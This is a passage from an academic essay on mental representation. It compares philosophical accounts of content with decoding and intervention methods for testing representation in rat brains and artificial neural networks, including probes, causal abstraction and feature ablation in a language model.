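If Egan is right that no natural relation gives a vehicle its content, a scientific theory should explain behaviour without appealing to content. A theory of vision, for example, should describe the mechanisms, the mathematical functions they compute, and how their states vary with conditions outside the animal. This is enough to explain why the animal succeeds or fails. Statements about what the states represent belong to an "intentional gloss", which connects the theory to the ability it is meant to explain.

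The choice of content then depends on what someone wants to explain. A biologist interested in how the frog fits into its environment will say that the frog's state represents a fly. A neuroscientist studying the frog's visual system may prefer "small dark moving thing". Neither has to be wrong. Once a theorist has chosen "fly", a frog that enters that state in front of a pellet misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

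Ramsey might object that Egan has turned representations back into causal relays. Egan replies that successful explanations often have this effect. For example, biochemists explained life through chemical processes, without appealing to the vital force that people once believed in.

The robot shows where Egan and Shea disagree. To explain why it wasted 6 metres, we have to compare the 20 in its memory with the 10 metres between the archive and the store. Egan can include this mismatch in her theory, because she allows the theory to describe how internal states relate to the world. Shea would add that the mismatch is a misrepresentation, and that this is a fact about the robot whether or not anyone is interested in it. His view seems better for the robot, because its task of reaching the store leaves little room for choosing another content. Egan's is more attractive for the frog, which gets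 fed whether its state represents flies or food.

### Can stored encodings be the basis of representation?

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard rejects the idea that representation starts with encodings. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. This works because someone already knows the letter, and the dots get their content from it. One encoding can get its content from another, but the chain has to end somewhere. The last encoding has no other source of content, so we could say only that it represents whatever it represents. Bickhard concludes that encodings cannot be the foundation of a mind.

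Bickhard argues that correlations between brain states and the world don't explain representation. Neural activity in a frog may match patterns of light, but only the scientist knows about the match. Bickhard adds that every law of nature supplies an unlimited number of such correspondences. In his alternative, interactivism, representation begins when a system anticipates how an interaction with its environment will go. If the frog's state prepares it to flick its tongue and get a meal, the frog itself can detect the failure when no meal comes.

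The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks a stored item has content simply because it is paired with something. It is weaker against Millikan and Shea, who don't require the frog to know about the correspondence, only that it affects whether the frog's actions succeed. But Bickhard also draws attention to the ability to detect one's own errors, which their accounts don't require. The robot has some of this ability, since it deletes a pointer from its map when it finds a locked door in that place.

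The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Bickhard. Enactivists explain cognition mainly through an organism's interaction with its environment. Hutto and Myin argue that correlation is not content, even when a biological function is added to it. They call this the "hard problem of content". Egan reports that enactivists respond by giving up content in explanations of cognition, though Hutto and Myin make an exception for language.

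Piccinini, in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, considers this dispute merely verbal. If Hutto and Myin reserve the word "representation" for states with the kind of meaning that language has, cognitive scientists can call the others "schmepresentations" and carry on. He is right that much of the disagreement makes no difference to experiments, whichever vocabulary is used, but one issue is substantive. Suppose a rat's place cells fire in a sequence that corresponds to a route straight through a new wall, and the rat then runs into the wall. A theorist has to decide whether the sequence was inaccurate or merely unhelpful. If she calls it inaccurate, she can predict that other journeys past the same spot will go wrong too.

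### The map that nobody consults

Three hypothetical delivery robots have identical, accurate maps in memory. They all follow a line on the floor from the dock to the store and deliver every parcel. The first has no program that can read the map. The second has a route planner that will read it if someone locks a door, but nobody ever has. The third has the same planner and used it last week.

| Robot | What happens if someone corrupts the map | Does the robot exploit the correspondence? |
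|---|---|---|
| No program can read the map | Nothing, even if someone locks a door | No, and it has no means to |
| A planner has never needed the map | The robot may take a bad route the first time someone locks a door | Not yet |
| A planner used the map last week | The robot may take a bad route the next time someone locks a door | Yes |

Most of the accounts agree that the first robot's map is not a representation. The map doesn't control any of the robot's movements, so it has not acquired a function in the way Dretske describes, and it has no consumer in Millikan's sense. Ramsey compares a similar case to driftwood on an uninhabited beach that happens to form a map of the way to a lake. The driftwood represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. On Egan's view, a theorist explaining how this robot gets around would have no reason to assign its map any content. Decoding the plan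 of the building from the robot's memory would show that the information is there, but not that the robot uses it.

Burge's account doesn't fit this pattern, because constancies concern how a perceptual state forms, not what happens to it afterwards. If the robot had built the map by looking around, its perceptions could have been accurate even if it never used the map. The map may also represent the building to somebody else. If the engineer stored it as a backup for herself, it is right or wrong for her, as a map in a drawer would be.

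The accounts differ on the second robot. If learning has to give each map its function, as in the barn, this map doesn't have one yet. For Millikan, however, a thing's function depends on the history of things of its kind. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs. If the manufacturer kept the planner because it had worked in earlier robots, the map in the new one could have content before its first detour. Shea offers exploited correspondence as a sufficient condition for content, so a map that doesn't meet it could still have content.

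The second robot's map seems to count as a representation. A hotel fire-escape plan with two exits swapped is wrong even if there is never a fire, because guests would follow it if there were one. Similarly, a wrong length for the archive in the second robot's map is already an error, because the planner is set up to treat that number as a distance. The same number in the first robot's memory is not an error, because that robot has no planner, but installing the planner would make it one without any change to the map.

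## Testing for representation in brains and artificial neural networks

Researchers can't read a rat's brain the way an engineer can read a delivery robot's program. People write the code that trains an artificial neural network, but training sets the strengths of the connections between its units, and a list of those strengths doesn't show what any unit is for. Researchers therefore rely on decoding, in which they predict a feature of the world from a system's internal state, and on interventions, in which they change that state and watch what the system does.

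For artificial networks, the decoder is usually a small program called a probe. Researchers train it on the internal states that some inputs produce and test it on the states that other inputs produce. In the 2010s, many of them took a successful probe as evidence that a network represented grammar or word meaning. By the time Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* appeared in 2021, it was much less clear what a successful probe showed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes found in a network and discovered that a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the removal mattered.

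### Information, usefulness, format and use

"Representation" still means different things in different laboratories. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish four aspects of an internal state:

- It carries information if it depends statistically on some feature of the world.
- The information is useful if it is relevant to the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat that is running through the maze to find food, but useful to one that is looking for a place to climb out.
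- The format is usable if later stages of processing can extract the information. Signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before it can do so easily.
- The system actually uses the state if the state affects later processing, even if behaviour doesn't change straight away.

Baker and colleagues group these aspects into three levels.

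| Level | What counts as a representation | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any state that carries information | A neuron's activity correlates with a stimulus |
| 2 | A state with useful information, in a usable format | A simple decoder can extract the information |
| 3 | A state that the system uses | Changing the state changes what the system does |

At Level 1, a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. If a robot has a map that its route planner has never needed, the map is a representation at Level 2 but not yet at Level 3.

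Level 1 does not account well for errors. Suppose someone puts on prism glasses that swap left and right. At first, she reaches to the left for a cup that is on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is, yet her visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, since each position still produces its own pattern. To explain the mistake, we have to consider how the pattern guides her hand. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case: when a language model gave a wrong answer, a probe could still find the right one in the model's internal state 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by guessing.

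Baker and colleagues nevertheless don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. Someone who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet use it to understand anyone, so it has little effect on her behaviour. Level 3 would exclude the phrase, although it may help explain how she later learns the language. A computer scientist who wants to compare ways of compressing images needs only Level 1. This is reasonable advice about vocabulary, but a researcher who wants to explain why an animal turned left needs evidence at Level 3, and people often support such explanations with evidence from a lower level. When Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse.

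### Two switches and a lamp

A small network can illustrate how information, format and use differ. Suppose a staircase has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. In the network, unit a is 1 when the top switch is up and 0 when it is down, and unit b does the same for the bottom switch. Together, a and b determine whether the switches differ, but if all four combinations are equally common, neither unit alone carries any information about whether they do.

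A linear decoder multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Call the weights u and v and the threshold t. To detect that the switches differ, the decoder would have to satisfy four conditions:

- When both units are 0, the total is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- When only a is 1, u > t.
- When only b is 1, v > t.
- When both are 1, u + v ≤ t.

The middle two conditions imply that u + v > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so u + v > t, which contradicts the last condition. The same argument applies if the decoder detects totals below the threshold instead. The best linear decoder gets three of the four combinations right.

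We can add a unit c that is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. A linear decoder will then always be right if it gives c a weight of 1, gives a and b weights of 0, and uses a threshold of 0.5. Unit c contains no information that a and b lacked. As Baker and colleagues point out, processing can't add information about an input, but it can make the information more usable.

Which information is usable depends on the decoder. A decoder that can multiply a by b doesn't need c, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when the units differ and 0 when they match. Neuroscientists often choose linear decoders because they assume the next stage of the brain could do something similar. Baker and colleagues note that a linear decoder may be too strict a test, because single neurons can do more than add and compare. It may also be too lenient, because a neuron is connected to only some of the cells that a decoder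 can read.

Suppose c is the only unit connected to the lamp, and someone cuts that connection.

| a | b | c | Lamp before the cut | Lamp after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Off | Off |

The decoder is still right every time, although the lamp no longer depends on c. A researcher could not tell the intact network from the damaged one using only the decoder's results. But if she forced c to 1 while both switches were down, the lamp would come on in the intact network and stay off in the damaged one.

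### Harding's criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns this kind of test into a procedure for language models. Harding proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She takes these criteria from theories that explain content by function and error, and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

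A successful probe is enough to satisfy the information criterion. To test for use, a researcher reduces the information about one property, leaves the rest of the internal state unchanged, and checks whether the system gets worse at its task. In Harding's example, a model must fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us." The model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If it uses the information that "man" is singular to do this, removing that information should make the two forms about equally likely.

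It is difficult to remove only that information. The same units may also carry information about which noun is the subject, and scrambling this would also disrupt the model's choice of verb. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings after the intervention as before. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network extracts the target information, so the researcher should train several plausible probes and check that the intervention makes all of their predictions less certain.

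The model also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose that before the intervention it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If both are at 50% afterward, the model has probably lost track of grammatical number. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may do worse on the task, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting a model's internal state. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the internal state until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the suspicion was probably right.

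*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, so researchers can't draw general conclusions about what a state represents. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything. The first objection has some merit, since we would like to say that a state represents the same thing when a model completes sentences as when it translates them. But the task is useful in Harding's account because it determines which outputs count as mistakes.

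### Checking a proposed computation

Removing information can show that a system needs it, but not what the system does with it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers change an internal state and compare the effects with those a proposed computation predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

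One way to do this is to work out whether the first pair matches, work out whether the second pair matches, and compare the results. Suppose a researcher thinks that a neural network does this, and that a certain group of units stores the result for the second pair. She can test her proposal by copying activity from one run of the network into another:

1. She runs the network on two matching pairs, and it answers yes.
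2. She runs it on an input whose second pair doesn't match, and records the activity of the group.
3. She runs the original input again, but replaces the group's activity with the recording.
4. If she is right, the network now answers no.

If each of the four objects can take two forms, there are 16 possible inputs, and so 256 ways to choose one input to run and one to copy from. If the proposal is right, the answer will change in 128 of these cases and stay the same in the other 128. If the group stored only what the third object was, some of these predictions would fail. For example, copying from an input with the same third object but a different fourth one would not change the answer.

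In general, let N be the network, H the proposed computation and τ a mapping from states of N to states of H. For every change i that the researcher makes to the network, let ω(i) be the corresponding change to the computation. The network implements the computation if

τ(N run with i) = H run with ω(i).

This resembles the equation programmers use to check that a string stands for a set of letters, with interventions in place of ordinary operations.

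When Geiger and others tested networks that had learned this task, they found no group of individual units that stored the result for one pair, but they did find weighted combinations of units that behaved as the computation required. This raises the familiar question of how much freedom researchers should have in choosing a mapping. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that if any mapping is allowed, however complicated, then under modest conditions a network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. This result is a version of Putnam's rock argument that satisfies Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals.

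Geiger and colleagues accept that these strange mappings count as implementations, but deny that every implementation is a good explanation. If a network really compares pairs, the same combination of units should work when someone replaces the faces in the second pair with arrows. I think this is the right test to add, because a mapping that fits all 256 cases but fails with arrows may only summarise those cases.

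### Rats that plan a route

*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few animal experiments that combine decoding with intervention. Each day, rats learned which of six sand-filled wells contained food and had to find it again 90 minutes later. In one version, they started from different sides of the arena, so they had to remember where the well was in the room. In the other, they started every trial of a session from the same box, so they could remember which way to run. When the researchers hid the surroundings with curtains, rats in the first version fell to chance, while rats in the second did as well as before.

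The researchers used miniature microscopes to record cells in the hippocampus during the ten seconds before a rat left its start box. They analysed 590 trials of the room-based task and 628 of the direction-based one. In both tasks, some of the active cells normally responded at a well elsewhere in the arena. In the room-based task, but not the direction-based one, the location decoded from this activity was closer to the correct well before correct choices than before errors.

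In a separate set of rats, the researchers used light to silence part of the hippocampus while the animals waited in the box. Nine rats in the room-based task made significantly worse choices, and eight in the direction-based task were unaffected. Light had no effect on control rats that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

The results suggest that rats can have information in the hippocampus about the wells without needing it to choose one. The case is less clear than the lamp, though, because the activity was less precise in the direction-based task, so the two groups differed in what information they had as well as in how they used it. The light also silenced cells regardless of what information they carried, which falls well short of Harding's requirement to leave everything else alone.

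### Counting objects and judging truth

Researchers can intervene much more precisely on artificial networks than on brains. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that had learned to count up to ten black shapes in an image without error. The network divides an image into square patches and updates a set of numbers for each patch through 12 layers. It also has a summary unit, another set of numbers, from which it takes its answer at the end.

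Huang and Chang made pairs of images that differed only in how many objects they contained. As in causal abstraction, they copied the state of one part of the network from its run on one image into its run on the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match the first image. They also trained linear probes to extract the total count from each part.

| Part of the network | Can a linear probe extract the count? | Does copying the state change the answer? |
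|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary unit, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary unit, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The object patches in the final layers are like unit c after the cut. They carry the count in a convenient format, but apparently no later step passes it on to the summary unit. More surprisingly, in the middle layers, copying the patch for an object that appears in both images can change the answer from 1 to 2, so the patch must carry something about the rest of the image. A linear probe might miss this for the same reason it can't extract a difference from a and b. Huang and Chang think the patches contain only rough traces of the count, and some of their other results support this. When they copied patches from an image with four objects into an image with one,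 the answer rose to 2 or 3 but not to 4.

Tiwari and colleagues compared decoding and intervention within a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A published probe could detect truth from the model's internal state. The researchers used a second network to break this state down into 16,384 features, of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

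They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists switched 13% of the answers, and removing 54 switched 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe switched about 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

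The researchers had selected the shared features partly for their influence, so it was expected that these would have more of it. The weak influence of the features that most closely matched the probe is more informative. The size of the gap is uncertain, however. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features switched 12% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

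### Interventions that mislead

In the staircase network, c is never 1 when the switches match, so a researcher who forces it to 1 creates a state the network never enters by itself. The unnatural state is harmless if she knows the wiring. But in a brain, such a state might set off a process that normally plays no part in the task, and she could mistake its effects for what the cells she changed normally do.

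Copying activity from another run reduces the risk, because the units take values they also take on some real input. But it can still produce combinations that never occur, as in the lamp example, where 0 and 1 are both ordinary values for c. Tiwari and colleagues checked that removing the shared features shrank the internal state by only about 6%, and that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. These checks rule out severe damage, though a model in an unusual state could still give an ordinary-looking answer.

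Silencing part of a brain is a much cruder change. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) found that briefly silencing the primary visual cortex of mice made them far worse at detecting faint patterns, but their performance recovered when the silencing continued. The mice could evidently do the task without this area, so the first result alone would have exaggerated how much they depended on it.

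Changing a state can also have no effect on behaviour even though the system uses that state. If two copies of c were connected to the lamp and either could turn it on, silencing one would change nothing. Corrupting a robot's map has no effect until someone locks a door and the robot needs another route. Averaging can also hide effects. *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 mice that had to weigh up evidence and choose a side. Silencing parts of the cortex tended to make the mice favour one side more when they were attending to the evidence, and less when they already favoured a side. A researcher who pooled all the trials might have seen little change.

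### What use leaves open

Even a perfect intervention may not show what a state represents. As Baker and colleagues point out, knowing which part of the frog's brain controls how it catches prey hasn't settled the dispute over what that part represents. A stroke there would also affect the frog's hunting, but not because of anything the damaged cells represented.

Tiwari and colleagues' results leave a similar question open. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The features may represent that a statement is true, as the researchers suppose, or they may only make the model more likely to answer "True". Removing them would produce more "False" answers in either case.

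Correlations aren't enough to establish what a cell represents either. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* notes that the activity of place cells correlates with both an animal's location and the direction it is about to take, but that neuroscientists usually say the cells represent only the location. The paper suggests that philosophers should stop trying to define representation and ask how describing cells as representing things helps scientists understand the causal structure of the brain.

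Researchers can still rule out some contents by varying the situation. In Gobbo and colleagues' experiment, many of the same cells were active in the start boxes before runs to the same well from different sides of the arena, which suggests that the activity was about the rat's destination rather than the direction in which it was going to run. On the first trial of the day, when the rats could not yet know where the food was, the cells for the well that the rat was about to visit were active more than chance would predict, but those for the correct well were not. This is evidence against the activity being about the food's location. The silencing experiment could not have distinguished these possibilities, because a rat that had lost track of its destination, its direction or the food would have made the same mistakes.
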